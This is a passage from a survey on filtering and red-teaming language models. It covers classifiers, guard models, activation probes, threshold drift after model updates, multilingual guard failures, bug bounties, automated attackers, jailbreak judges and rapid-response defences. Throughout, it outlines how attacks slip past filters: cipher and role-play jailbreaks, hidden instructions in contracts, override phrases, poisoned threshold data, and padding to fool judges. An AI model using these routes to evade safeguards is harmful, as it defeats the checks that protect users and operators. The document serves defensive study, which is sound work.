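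The main danger is that the classifier may learn the wrong distinction. If the attacks in the training data are longer than the harmless texts, or mention passwords more often, the classifier will learn to use those differences. Corll found that early versions of a classifier relied on fragments of words such as "secret" and "confidential", so they detected texts about sensitive subjects rather than attacks. To correct this, Corll matched attacks with harmless examples of the same language, format, topic and approximate length. The final classifier is also linear but uses overlapping fragments of three to five characters instead of embeddings.

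On 524 test cases, Corll's classifier caught 96% of the attacks in a fraction of a millisecond each. Meta's smallest Prompt Guard 2, with 22 million parameters, caught 44% and typically took 49 milliseconds. The comparison favours Corll's classifier somewhat, since Corll had trained it for this task and used Prompt Guard as supplied. Corll's classifier also flagged 11% of the harmless cases, against 5% for Prompt Guard. On a harder set of harmless documents about security, many of which quote or discuss attacks, Corll's classifier flagged 52% and Prompt Guard flagged 21%.

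Because attacks are usually rare, a classifier that flags 11% of harmless queries is unsuitable for blocking on its own. It could still be useful as the first stage of a cascade, where a classifier that needs little compute screens every query and sends suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more.

### Guard models

The more compute-intensive classifier is usually a guard model. The smallest guards, such as Meta's Prompt Guard, output only a score, while larger ones generate their verdict as text. *SelfGrader* (2026) describes Meta's Llama Guard, which outputs "safe" or "unsafe", and GuardReasoner, which writes out several steps of reasoning before its verdict. An operator who wants an adjustable threshold can use the probability that the guard assigns to the word "unsafe" instead of the word itself.

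Developers can fine-tune a guard on labelled examples. *DecipherGuard* (2025) describes fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard to output "unsafe" after disguised jailbreaks, which took 58 minutes on two consumer graphics cards. The training set contained no harmless prompts, so the training did not directly penalise blocking them. Alternatively, a developer can put the rules, with a few labelled examples if needed, into the prompt of a general-purpose model. This requires no training, and the developer can change the policy by editing the prompt, but the model has to process those instructions with every request. Speed is a problem for large guards of either kind. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) gives their detection rates as about 93% to 95% but describes them as too slow for applications that need a verdict within 100 milliseconds.

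A guard also has to suit the kind of attack it is meant to block. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) tested a small Llama Guard on documents that a system had fetched to answer a user's question. It caught 44% of prompt injections and flagged 46% of harmless documents, so it did no better than chance. Llama Guard was trained to detect harmful content, which an injected instruction need not contain.

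Even guards built for prompt injection can fail on unfamiliar text. Heimann and colleagues at Ivo AI tested eleven of them on contracts. When a company uses a language model to review a contract, the other party has a motive to hide instructions in it, such as one to leave a clause out of the summary. The researchers planted nine such instructions in each of 60 contracts from a public collection and compared every altered contract with its original. The table shows some results. The ranking score is roughly the share of pairs in which the altered contract scored higher than the original, so guessing would give 0.5.

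| Filter | Harmless contracts flagged | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|
| deepset | 100% | 0.59 |
| ProtectAI, version 2 | 43% | 0.52 |
| ProtectAI, version 1 | 2.4% | 0.51 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 22 million parameters | 0% | 0.49 |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86 million parameters | 0.2% | 0.66 |
| Horizon Labs | 12% | 0.89 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted | 5% | 0.97 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 0% | 1.00 |

The smaller Prompt Guard 2 produces no false positives only because it flags nothing. Horizon Labs' guard, which its developers trained on injections in documents, looks much better. But its score also rose in most cases when the researchers inserted harmless text, so it was partly detecting edits to the contract.

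In further tests of the small guards, researchers added a stock phrase telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, and the average score from the larger Prompt Guard 2 rose from 0.04 to 0.94. The same demands without the phrase mostly passed. Surrounding text also hid attacks. The older ProtectAI guard flagged three of four bluntly worded instructions on their own, but only 2% of contracts that contained one of those three.

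Long documents also cause false alarms. Most of these guards process no more than 512 tokens at a time, so the researchers divided each contract into chunks and flagged the whole contract if any chunk exceeded the threshold. If a guard wrongly flags 1% of chunks and the errors are independent, the probability that it wrongly flags a 50-chunk contract is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%.

The two Claude models did much better when prompted to consider whom an instruction addresses and what it would do. Haiku, the cheaper one, still flagged more than 80% of contracts that contained a harmless instruction addressed to an AI. Having Opus recheck everything Haiku flagged eliminated those errors. This cascade caught 90% of the planted instructions on the company's own contracts with no false positives, at less than a sixth of the cost of using Opus for everything.

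An attacker can also spread a request over several messages that each look harmless. Pratap and colleagues tested a monitor that rescored the whole conversation after each of four messages and accumulated the evidence. It raised an alarm in only 12% of the 2,526 conversations that ended in a successful jailbreak, and in 15% of the others. The published figures combine runs scored by a keyword list with an equal number scored by a language model, so a good language-model monitor may do better than 12%.

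### Activation probes

When a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers, so the protected model in effect takes the place of the embedding model.

*NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) detects attempts to extract private information from an assistant by applying logistic regression to the model's activations at the last token of a prompt. Das and Fioretto found that the activation pattern marking such an attempt depends on the context, so a classifier trained for one setting may not work in another. To detect attacks spread over several messages, they also track how far the activations drift over the conversation.

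Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a probe that keeps scoring while the model writes its reply, so that the system can stop a response partway through. Let ψ_t be the activations of all layers at token t, joined into one long list. The probe computes

z_t = w · ψ_t + b and p_t = sigmoid(z_t),

where p_t is the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful, given everything up to token t. One odd token can produce a high score by accident, so during training the probe averages over a window of 16 tokens:

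z̄_t = (z_t + z_{t−1} + … + z_{t−15}) / 16.

In service it uses a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, which requires storing only one number between tokens.

The difficult part is training, because each label describes a whole exchange. Suppose two conversations open with the same innocent question about garden fertiliser. One continues with tomatoes and the other with a request for help making a bomb. An ordinary loss, which counts every token equally, would treat the opening as harmless in one conversation and harmful in the other, and push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 for it. But the opening really is harmless, and a probe that was half suspicious of every such question would be useless. Cunningham and colleagues therefore weight the tokens by how suspicious they look:

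L = Σ a_t · ℓ(y, sigmoid(z̄_t)), with a_t = exp(z̄_t / T) / Σ_k exp(z̄_k / T).

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. The loss for a single token, ℓ(y, p), is −log p if y = 1 and −log(1 − p) if y = 0. The constant T controls how strongly the weights are concentrated on the most suspicious tokens, and the researchers set it to 1.

If 90 of an exchange's 100 scored tokens have a smoothed score of −4 and the last 10 have +4, those 10 tokens get 99.7% of the total weight. If the exchange is harmful, the loss is about 0.03, because the probe rated the last 10 tokens correctly. With equal weights the loss would be about 3.6, almost all of it a penalty for correctly rating the opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the weighted loss is about 4.0, against 0.4 with equal weights. This harsh penalty makes sense because one false alarm is enough to cut off a reply.

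Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from red-teaming, with the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did almost as well as a guard fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 and better than a guard about a third of that size, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions. Because the attacks were recordings, the attackers could not adapt to the probe. The probe and the Haiku guard made fairly different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either alone.

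The probe's main advantage is that it adds little computation, because it reads activations the protected model has already computed. It performs one multiplication and one addition per activation. In a model with 46 layers that each produce 4,096 activations per token, this comes to 2 × 46 × 4,096 = 376,832 operations per token. A separate guard with 4 billion parameters needs about two operations per parameter, or 8 billion per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

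A probe reads the model's activations, so the model has to process the prompt first. This means a probe isn't strictly a filter in front of the model. A probe at the last token of the prompt can still block a request before the reply begins, but it doesn't save the computation used to process the prompt. Using a probe leaves the model's weights unchanged, but the operator needs access to the activations, which customers of closed models do not have.

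### Setting the threshold

To set a threshold, an operator usually scores a large sample of harmless prompts and chooses a value that only a small share of them exceed. With 1,000 prompts and a target false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold lies near the tenth-highest score. Because chance determines which unusual prompts end up in the sample, the true rate will typically fall between about 0.7% and 1.3%. For a target of 0.1%, the operator would need about 10,000 prompts to get the same relative precision.

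The resulting rate applies only to traffic that resembles the sample. Meta supplied its first Prompt Guard, which has 86 million parameters, with a default threshold of 0.5. Heimann and colleagues found that, at this threshold, the guard wrongly flagged 6% of the public contracts and 17% of their company's own. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* reports that a Prompt Guard of the same size flagged 69% of harmless retrieved documents. Manuals and how-to guides contain many commands, and a filter that does not receive the user's question has little basis for telling these from injected ones.

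### When the protected model changes

A probe's threshold can also fail when the traffic stays the same. The test-and-filter defence assumes that the protected model doesn't change, but the model's supplier may release a new version. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, trained probes on public models with up to 9 billion parameters and set each threshold for a 1% false-positive rate. They then replaced each model with its successor and kept the same probe and threshold.

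The study covered 16 updates and tested two of them on a second dataset as well, making 18 cases. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of these. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, yet the probe still ranked prompts almost as well as before. Its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, fell only from 0.917 to 0.911.

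The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If an update adds 2 to every score, the order stays the same, but many more harmless prompts exceed the old threshold. An operator who checks only AUROC after an update will miss the problem.

In one case the scores moved the other way, and the share of harmful prompts detected fell from 74% to 37%, again with almost no change in AUROC. This failure is more dangerous than blocking harmless questions, which users complain about, because attackers don't report successful attacks.

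In the first part of the study, eight of the nine updates caused over-blocking. Most of those nine updates turned a base model, which only continues text, into one that follows instructions. The nine later updates mostly started from models that already followed instructions, and two of them caused over-blocking while one caused the loss of detection. The researchers also formatted prompts differently in the two parts, so the type of update may not fully explain the gap. Either way, customers who move between finished versions of a model should probably expect fewer failures than the worst case suggests.

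The operator can repair this by keeping the harmless prompts used to set the original threshold, scoring them again with the new model, and picking a new threshold. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report this repair, it brought the average false-positive rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target. The repair doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the worst case above, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts after the repair, compared with 40% before the update.

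The stored prompts also need protection from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones and reset the threshold, the filter let through more than 98% of harmful prompts. A 1% target allows ten stored prompts to score above the threshold. The planted prompts were those ten, so the new threshold ended up above every harmless score.

Guards that read only text do not have this problem, because their scores do not depend on the protected model's activations.

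### When the user writes in another language

A guard's verdict may also change when the user switches language. Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards*, tested this with guards for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a banking system. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request and the steps so far, then decides whether to allow the action. For 1,220 labelled steps, the researchers translated only the user's request into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic, so the correct verdicts stayed the same.

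In a test of 19 guards, the effect of translating requests on accuracy depended on the guard's size. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, translation into French changed an average of 1.5% of verdicts and translation into Amharic 4.4%, after subtracting the changes caused by altering some spaces. Every statistically significant drop in detection occurred in a guard with fewer than 10 billion parameters. The largest was in Nemotron Nano 9B, which caught 54% of unsafe steps with English requests and about 47% with Amharic ones. Open models with 12 to 30 billion parameters tended to block more harmless steps instead. The false-positive rate of Nemotron 3.5 30B rose from 34% in English to 39% in Amharic.

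When requests were translated, guards built specifically for agents changed their verdicts more often than general models did, though not always for the worse. One of them, ShieldAgent, wrongly blocked more steps in English than in any other language tested. Rewording the requests in English had less effect than translating them.

Some cases are much more extreme than these averages. When the researchers translated one request for a hotel recommendation into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard blocked 92% of its 26 steps, up from 12%. The study used only 58 different requests, so a few such cases can move an average considerably, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that their error margins are probably too narrow.

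The strongest models' verdicts hardly changed when the researchers translated the request. Claude Sonnet 5 showed no significant shift in the three languages tested, and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave the same verdicts in all five. But Gemini also gave the same verdicts when the request was removed, because it could judge these steps from the rest of the record, which stayed in its original language. Its stability therefore does not show that it understands Amharic requests equally well. The evidence is less reassuring for chatbot filters, which have to judge the user's message itself. Demirkiran and Ernstberger cite earlier work in which translating harmful requests into less common languages bypassed GPT-4's safeguards.

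## How does adversarial testing find what a filter misses?

A filter's designers can test it on the attacks they know about, but they also need to find the ones they did not think of. Operators look for these by hiring experts, paying members of the public to try attacks, running automated searches and monitoring their own traffic. These methods need different kinds of access and tend to reveal different failures. They all require someone to judge whether an attack really worked, which is surprisingly difficult.

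### Experts and public bounties

Expert testers work for the developer, a contractor or a government institute. They must at least be able to query the system, and developers often tell them how the defence works. The testers' skilled time is the main expense. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari, 2026) describes manual testing as slow, expensive and uneven in coverage, which makes it hard to repeat after every change to a system.

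Experts are good at combining tricks and persisting after the obvious ones fail. Nobody in a paid bounty found a universal jailbreak for one of Anthropic's filter systems, a two-stage cascade. Experts working outside the bounty did find some, according to Cunningham and colleagues, though they needed considerable effort and automated tools. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) draws on 28 jailbreaks from bounty submissions, government testers and published papers. Most came from experienced testers, and 19 used ciphers to disguise the request and the reply, a technique that a test set of plainly worded attacks would not include.

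A public bounty brings in many more people. For Anthropic's first bounty, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of 800 applicants, of whom about 183 took an active part. Participants could query the protected model and received a description of its defences. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report and paid $95,000 in total. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The payments come to about $20 an hour, excluding Anthropic's staff and computing costs. Participants' methods included role-play, encodings, text inside images and conversations that escalated gradually.

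Participants in a bounty programme look for the attacks it rewards. In the first programme, an answer earned the full reward once it contained half the detail that an unprotected model would give, so participants had no financial reason to look for a more powerful attack. Anthropic later raised the maximum reward to $35,000, added 5% for each answer with at least three-quarters of the detail, and shifted rewards towards attacks that worked on more questions.

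### Automated search

In an automated search, one language model proposes an attack, the protected system responds, a judge scores the response, and the first model revises the attack. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes several families of such methods. Some refine a single prompt, some collect tactics people have used in public, and others build a library of strategies for later attempts.

The search needs query access, some feedback and, above all, computing power. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, generated 110,592 attacks in three training runs, each on a single data-centre graphics card. That is more than a human team could practically write. Automated search is therefore well suited to finding variations on a known weakness and to repeating a test after each update.

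An automated attacker tends to overlook whatever its designers left out of its training. OpenAI used one to make GPT-5.6 more resistant to prompt injection and other attacks. *GPT-Red* (2026), which describes this attacker, acknowledges that it has had less training on images, attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks that seek forbidden content. Its failure to find flaws in those areas would therefore be weaker evidence that none exist.

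### Live traffic

Only the operator, or someone with access to its logs, can monitor live traffic. Monitoring shows what real attackers do, including things no tester thought of, but it requires storage, reviewers and rules to protect users' privacy. It is also much better at finding false alarms than missed attacks. In the earlier example, a filter that stops 95 of the 100 attacks among a million daily queries lets five through. A reviewer who reads 1,000 randomly chosen queries that passed the filter has about a 0.5% chance of seeing any of the five.

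Reviewers can improve their odds of finding missed attacks by reading the queries that only just passed. Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged 0.05% of live traffic in a month-long trial that blocked nothing. An activation probe first sent about 5.5% of the traffic to a second classifier, so for every exchange the system flagged, it cleared about 109 others after the second check. Any missed attack that looked slightly suspicious should be among those cleared exchanges, but one that the probe classified as harmless would not be.

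### Deciding whether an attack worked

A language model's reply is harder to score than an image label because it may comply only in part or contain confident nonsense. Early studies counted an attack as successful if the reply did not contain a stock refusal phrase. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, show that this method can greatly overstate success. Attacks that used less common languages had an average success rate of 96.0% by this method, but 2.7% when a language model judged the replies using more detailed scoring instructions.

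Sharma and colleagues developed a stricter protocol, which Cunningham and colleagues later used with some changes:

1. The developer chooses eight questions in one domain that the system should refuse to answer. The original study used ten.
2. A model without safeguards answers them, and a language model turns the key information in its answers into a list of criteria, or rubric, for each question.
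3. A tester looks for a single strategy that will make the protected system answer all eight.
4. A language model counts how many criteria each answer meets.
5. An answer counts as harmful if it meets at least half as many criteria as the unprotected model's answer.

If the unprotected model typically meets 12 criteria, an answer counts as harmful if it meets at least six. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeds on more than five of the eight questions.

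The comparison with an unprotected model is useful because disguising a request often makes the answer worse. When Cunningham and colleagues disguised a standard set of difficult science questions in two ways, Claude Opus 4's accuracy dropped from 74% to 32% with one disguise and to 49% with the other. An attacker who gets past the filter this way may receive an answer that is wrong or incomplete.

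The cut-off of one half is a matter of judgement and greatly affects the results. In the first bounty, nine of 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions by this standard. When Sharma and colleagues required about as much detail as the unprotected model gave, no report contained answers to more than five.

Participants also learned to exploit the scoring. Some reworded a forbidden question until it was nearly harmless, while others obtained very long answers that met the grading criteria through length alone. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the weakest part of their set-up was the grading rather than the filter. In later automated tests, they added a check that the reply answered the original harmful question.

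### How often automated judges are wrong

Judges that follow a structured procedure seem to do better than those that give a single overall verdict. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges with human labels on two datasets of 400 and 330 replies. The best, JADES, splits the harmful question into parts and scores each one. It wrongly counted 5.8% of failed attacks as successes on the first dataset and 3.9% on the second. JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, did much worse. On the second dataset, which contained no outright refusals, more than a third of the successes it reported were failed attacks. JADES's developers created the first dataset, but JADES also ranked first on the second.

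Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four judges on 596 replies with human labels. A classifier built for the task caught 97% of the harmful replies, but 16.5% of the replies it flagged were harmless. Three small general-purpose language models caught only between 6% and 65% of the harmful replies, though Gao had not tuned their instructions, and better wording might have helped. The same set of attacks could therefore look very successful or almost useless, depending on the judge.

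One can correct for such errors if they are known. Let p be the true share of harmful replies, r the share of harmful replies that the judge catches, and q the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. The judge will report a success rate of

R = r·p + q·(1 − p), which gives p = (R − q) / (r − q).

Gao suggests a simpler correction: multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that really are harmful. For the dedicated classifier this is 0.835. But precision depends on how common harmful replies are, so a correction measured on one mix of replies can be badly wrong on another. Harmful replies made up about 45% of Gao's data, and Gao's figures imply that q is about 0.16. If only 1% of replies were harmful, as might happen with a good filter, the classifier would give a success rate of about 17%. Multiplying by 0.835 reduces this only to 14%, whereas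 the full formula recovers the true 1%. The real error would probably be smaller, since most failed attacks end in plain refusals, which are easy to recognise.

The problem gets worse when testers make many attempts and count a goal as reached if any attempt succeeds. Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, examined one attack that makes up to 10,000 attempts per question. A judge that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 will report about ten successes in 10,000 attempts even if every attempt fails. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per question instead of stopping at the first.

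They also found that four well-known judges were only slightly better than chance at telling harmful replies from harmless ones. This partly reflects how they chose and labelled the replies. They labelled only replies that another judge had already flagged, which left out the easy cases, and they counted a reply as harmful if the model tried to comply, even if its instructions would not work. A judge designed to look for useful information would therefore disagree with some of those labels even if it worked correctly. Polling several judges would not always fix the problem, because on some kinds of request the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still consistently wrong.

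Gao also showed that adding innocuous text around an unchanged harmful reply can fool judges. It reversed between 57% and 100% of the small language models' correct verdicts, but only 3.4% of the dedicated classifier's. An automated attacker that trains against a fragile judge may therefore learn to fool the judge instead of the protected system.

### Why testers repeat themselves

A tester rewarded only for success has little reason to try anything new. Once the pupil in the earlier example gets the answers through a play, asking for a puppet show and then a radio drama will produce two more successes, but the school will learn almost nothing from them.

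The same thing happens in automated search, and the usual training method shows why. The attacking model writes a group of attempts, each with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Training then makes each attempt more or less likely according to

A = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation.

If four of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. A success gets the same score whether it uses a new idea or repeats an old one, so the model gradually favours whatever already works.

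Tava measured this drift as the average distance between the embeddings of eight attacks on the same goal. By the end of training, the distance had fallen to about 62% of its starting value, averaged over three runs. The success rate against the original defender rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, variety increased at first, so a shorter experiment could have missed the decline. Updating the defender during training delays the loss of variety but does not prevent it, according to *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026).

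Attacks that lack variety may make poor training data for a defence. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared two automated attackers that plant prompt injections. One succeeded on 69% of the training tasks and the other on 33%. They then trained the same small model on each attacker's successes and tested it on unfamiliar attacks. The model trained on the more successful attacker's examples did worse. The strongest test attack succeeded on 19 of 40 tasks against it, compared with 11 of 40 against the other model. The more successful attacker also produced the weaker defence in two of the other three comparisons, but by only one or two tasks. These experiments changed the model's weights, so they do not test a filter directly, but a filter trained on many versions of one trick would probably have the same weakness.

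One remedy is to reward novelty. Measuring novelty by wording does not work well, because an attacker can satisfy the measure by rephrasing or adding irrelevant text. The *PIPETTE* researchers instead have a language model describe how each successful attack works, and build a dictionary of strategies from the descriptions. A new attack earns an additional reward of

S × (1 − E),

where S is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails, and E runs from 0 to 1 according to how fully the known strategies explain it. A reworded puppet show earns almost nothing, and so does a strange idea that fails. The dictionary keeps old strategies, so the attacker cannot earn the reward again by returning to one after a break. On one model, the resulting dictionary scored about 0.60 for how well it explained a separate set of attacks, compared with about 0.20 for the dictionary from an ordinary attacker. A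 language model assigns these scores too, so they are subject to the same kinds of error as other automated judgements.

Another remedy is to keep an archive. *Incremental Speciation in Evolutionary Red Teaming of Large Language Models* (2026) describes methods that divide possible attacks into a grid, for example by style and type of harm, and keep the best attack found for each cell. Empty cells show the tester where to look next. But the designer has to choose the categories in advance, so the grid has no cell for a kind of attack the designer didn't foresee.

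In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), a diversity reward slightly reduced the red-teaming model's success on familiar goals but increased it on new ones, which is a good trade for a defender. With some settings, however, the reward made training collapse, and the researchers could not explain why.

### What a list of failures says about the rest

The failures that testers find are a sample, and what it contains depends on how they searched. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) explains a statistical method, which comes from studies of animal species, for estimating what a sample has missed. If many species turn up only once, there are probably more that nobody has seen. If f₁ of n observations belong to species seen exactly once, the chance that the next observation is a new species is approximately f₁/n. For example, if testers record 200 successful attacks, and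 12 of them each use a strategy that appears only once, the next success has about a 6% chance of using a new one.

This estimate applies only if the next attack comes from the same source as the first 200. A real attacker may have different skills, more time or a different goal. The estimate can also be too low. If an automated tester has settled on three tricks and used each of them dozens of times, f₁ is zero and so is the estimate, even if other tricks would get past the filter.

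If all 3,000 independent attempts in a test fail, one can be 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below about 0.1%, but the result doesn't show how often other kinds of attempt would succeed.

### A worked case: ACEA

Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *ACEA*, present a platform where an attacker targets a language model and a defender protects it over repeated rounds, without changing any model's weights. In each round, the attacker writes a prompt, which the defender can block, rewrite or allow. The defender can also edit the target's reply. A judge scores the result, and the platform can give both sides hints for the next round.

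The researchers gave the target invented secrets, such as fake account numbers, so that the judge can check a supposed leak against a list. When the defender blocks a prompt, the platform still runs it on the target and scores the reply without delivering it. This shows whether the filter stopped a dangerous attack or one that would have failed anyway.

Two defenders were tested against the same automated attacker. The stronger one checks the prompt for suspicious patterns, has a language model rate the prompt's intent, and scans the reply for confidential data. The weaker one asks a language model a single yes-or-no question about the prompt. Each defender was tested with both a large language model and a small one. The table shows the share of rounds in which the attack succeeded, with 30 rounds per run. The GPT-4o figures are averages of three runs.

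| Defender | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemma 3 27B | Ministral 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, large model | 0% | 3% | not tested | 0% |
| Stronger, small model | 0% | 0% | not tested | 0% |
| Weaker, large model | 4% | 0% | not tested | 63% |
| Weaker, small model | 13% | 0% | 3% | 70% |

The last column shows the clearest result. With Ministral as the target, attacks succeeded in 19 and 21 of 30 rounds against the weaker defender and in none against the stronger one. With Gemini as the target, both defenders look excellent because the target itself refused nearly everything. In one 30-round run, the weaker defender had a perfect defence rate although it had blocked nothing. Shen and colleagues therefore also report an "attributed" defence rate, which was zero in that run because it counts only rounds in which the defender blocked or altered something.

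Their claim that the defender's design matters more than the size of its language model is less well supported. The stronger defender was already at or near 0% with the small model, so the larger one had no room to improve. For the weaker defender, the gap between 63% and 70% is two rounds. Chance alone can produce bigger gaps, since three identical runs against GPT-4o gave success rates of 20%, 0% and 20%.

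The platform also did not record which models it was using. Shen and colleagues worked out the targets' names afterwards by matching the times of the runs against a log of requests. They consider the match weaker for Gemini and Gemma, each of which appeared in only one matched run. A name such as "GPT-4o" does not identify the exact version. The comparison between defenders in the last column is unaffected, because it needs only the target to have stayed the same. Statements about how well a particular model resists attack are much less reliable, and nobody can repeat the experiment exactly. The judge was never identified, so no one can look up or measure its error rate. Logging the exact version of every model, including the judge, would have prevented these problems.

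### Testing the parts and the whole

The weaker defender's perfect score shows why an operator should test the model alone, the filter alone and the two together. Testing the model alone shows which attacks the filter has to stop. Testing the filter alone, on attacks and on harmless inputs, shows what it would let through if the model became less cautious. Neither test is enough to predict how the whole system will behave. A garbled prompt may pass the filter and count as a miss, yet be useless as an attack because the model cannot understand it either, whereas a prompt in cipher is dangerous if the model can decode it and the filter cannot.

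Sharma and colleagues measured how much each defence contributed, using a sample of prompts from their bounty. A model with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of the prompts, and ordinary safety training reduced this only to 14%. Adding an input filter reduced it to 2%, and adding an output filter as well reduced it to 0.5%. The starting figure is low partly because many participants had reworded their questions until little harm was left in them.

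Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025), in *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, point out that components that are safe individually can be unsafe in combination, and that attackers do not care whether a weakness lies in the AI or in the ordinary software around it. In Anthropic's first bounty, for example, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but the classifiers had worked correctly. A programming error had let up to 128 more tokens of the reply reach the user after the output filter flagged it.

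## How do test findings become a better filter?

When testers report a prompt that got past the filter, blocking that exact prompt achieves little, because an attacker can change a few words and try again. To block the variants too, without blocking harmless requests that look similar, engineers need other material from the testers and from the running system.

### What the engineers need

The prompt the pupil used to get the tutoring assistant to give away the answers in a play is an attack example. A filter trained on that prompt alone might learn only to recognise the characters' names. Adding generated variants, such as the same trick with a puppet show or another school subject, gives the filter a better chance of recognising the trick itself. Matched harmless examples, such as a request for a play about photosynthesis, keep it from blocking every play. A short description of the strategy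 helps whoever writes the variants to change the details but keep the trick.

The filter's score for a missed prompt shows how large a repair the filter needs. If the threshold is 0.5 and the pupil's prompt scored 0.48, a slightly lower threshold would have stopped it, but would also block more harmless requests. If the prompt scored 0.02, no sensible threshold would help, and the engineers need a new rule or new training examples. They can also check the logs to see whether other pupils have used the trick, and test the update on ordinary traffic from those logs.

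### An early loop for image classifiers

Dasgupta and Gupta (2022), in *Dual-filtering (DF) schemes for learning systems to prevent adversarial attacks*, described a loop that runs without human reviewers. It places one set of checks before a frozen image classifier and another after it:

1. The system picks a sequence of simple image operations, such as blurring and edge detection, and measures how they change the image. If the measurements fall outside the range for genuine images, it rejects the image and stores it in a collection of attacks.
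2. Otherwise the classifier labels the image, and an outlier detector checks whether the image is typical of that label. If it is not, the system rejects the image and adds it to the same collection.
3. Images that pass both checks go into a collection of clean images.
4. Once it has stored enough attacks, a search program looks for better sequences and thresholds for the first check. The clean images retrain the outlier detector.

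An attack that only the second check catches therefore becomes training material for the first, which may stop similar images earlier next time.

A search for good sequences of operations is necessary because no single operation catches enough attacks. In a test on MNIST digits, each caught between 50% and 75%. The order of operations affects speed, so different orders count as different sequences, and 17 operations can form nearly a quadrillion sequences of six or more. Dasgupta and Gupta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best sequences found so far. Scores were higher for sequences that were accurate, fast and made up of different kinds of operation.

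More data helped the outlier detector only modestly. Adding clean examples in four steps raised its accuracy from 86% to 93% against one simple attack, and by one and three percentage points against two others.

The loop's weakness is that the system supplies its own labels. An attack that passes both checks enters the clean collection, and the next version of the detector learns to treat it as normal.

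### Rapid Response: one example and a thousand variants

The benchmark by Peng and colleagues measures how well the operator of a language model can defend against jailbreaks using very few examples. It covers six jailbreak strategies. In one, an attacking model keeps revising a prompt until it works. The others hide the request inside an innocent-looking task, get the model to relax its rules, use a very long prompt full of examples, escalate over several messages, or put the request in cipher. Each strategy also has an altered version, such as a different cipher, to represent an attacker who adjusts an old trick. The training, test and altered attacks each pursue a different set of 100 harmful goals, so a filter cannot do well just by memorising topics.

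In the main test, the defender sees one successful jailbreak for each strategy. A language model then writes 1,000 variants of each, keeping the strategy but changing the harmful goal. The defender combines these variants with harmless prompts from WildChat and uses them to update the defence in one of five ways. The table shows each method's results, averaged over the three protected models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B).

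| Method | What the defender updates | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Guard fine-tuning | The weights of the guard model | Largest reduction on both familiar and altered strategies |
| Pattern rules | Regular expressions, which a language model writes and revises | More than a 15-fold reduction on familiar strategies, much weaker on altered ones |
| Embedding classifier | A logistic regression on text embeddings | Also much weaker on altered strategies |
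| Examples for the guard | The guard's prompt, which gains the five most similar known attacks | Lost less of its effect on altered strategies |
| Defensive suffix | A reminder added to the end of the user's prompt | Sometimes did better on altered strategies than on familiar ones |

Fine-tuning the guard cut the attack success rate by 99.6% on familiar strategies and 93.6% on altered ones. These are relative reductions, so if attacks had originally succeeded half the time, they would now succeed 0.2% of the time with a familiar strategy and 3.2% with an altered one. An attacker who adjusts an old trick would succeed about 16 times as often as one who reuses it, but far less often than before the update.

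Most of this improvement depended on the variants. When Peng and colleagues trained the guard on the observed jailbreaks alone, attacks using familiar and altered strategies succeeded 12% of the time on average. With 1,000 variants per strategy, the rate fell to about 1.3%. When training without variants, the researchers repeated the observed jailbreaks to keep the training set at its usual size, so the gain came from variety and not from longer training. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less. Replacing the weakest model with the strongest reduced the success rate by about 40%, and not every increase in capability helped.

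Some variants were faulty. One was meant to be a request for bomb-making instructions but was instead a question about how to make an emergency warning device from household items. A guard that learns to block such a request becomes more likely to block other harmless ones.

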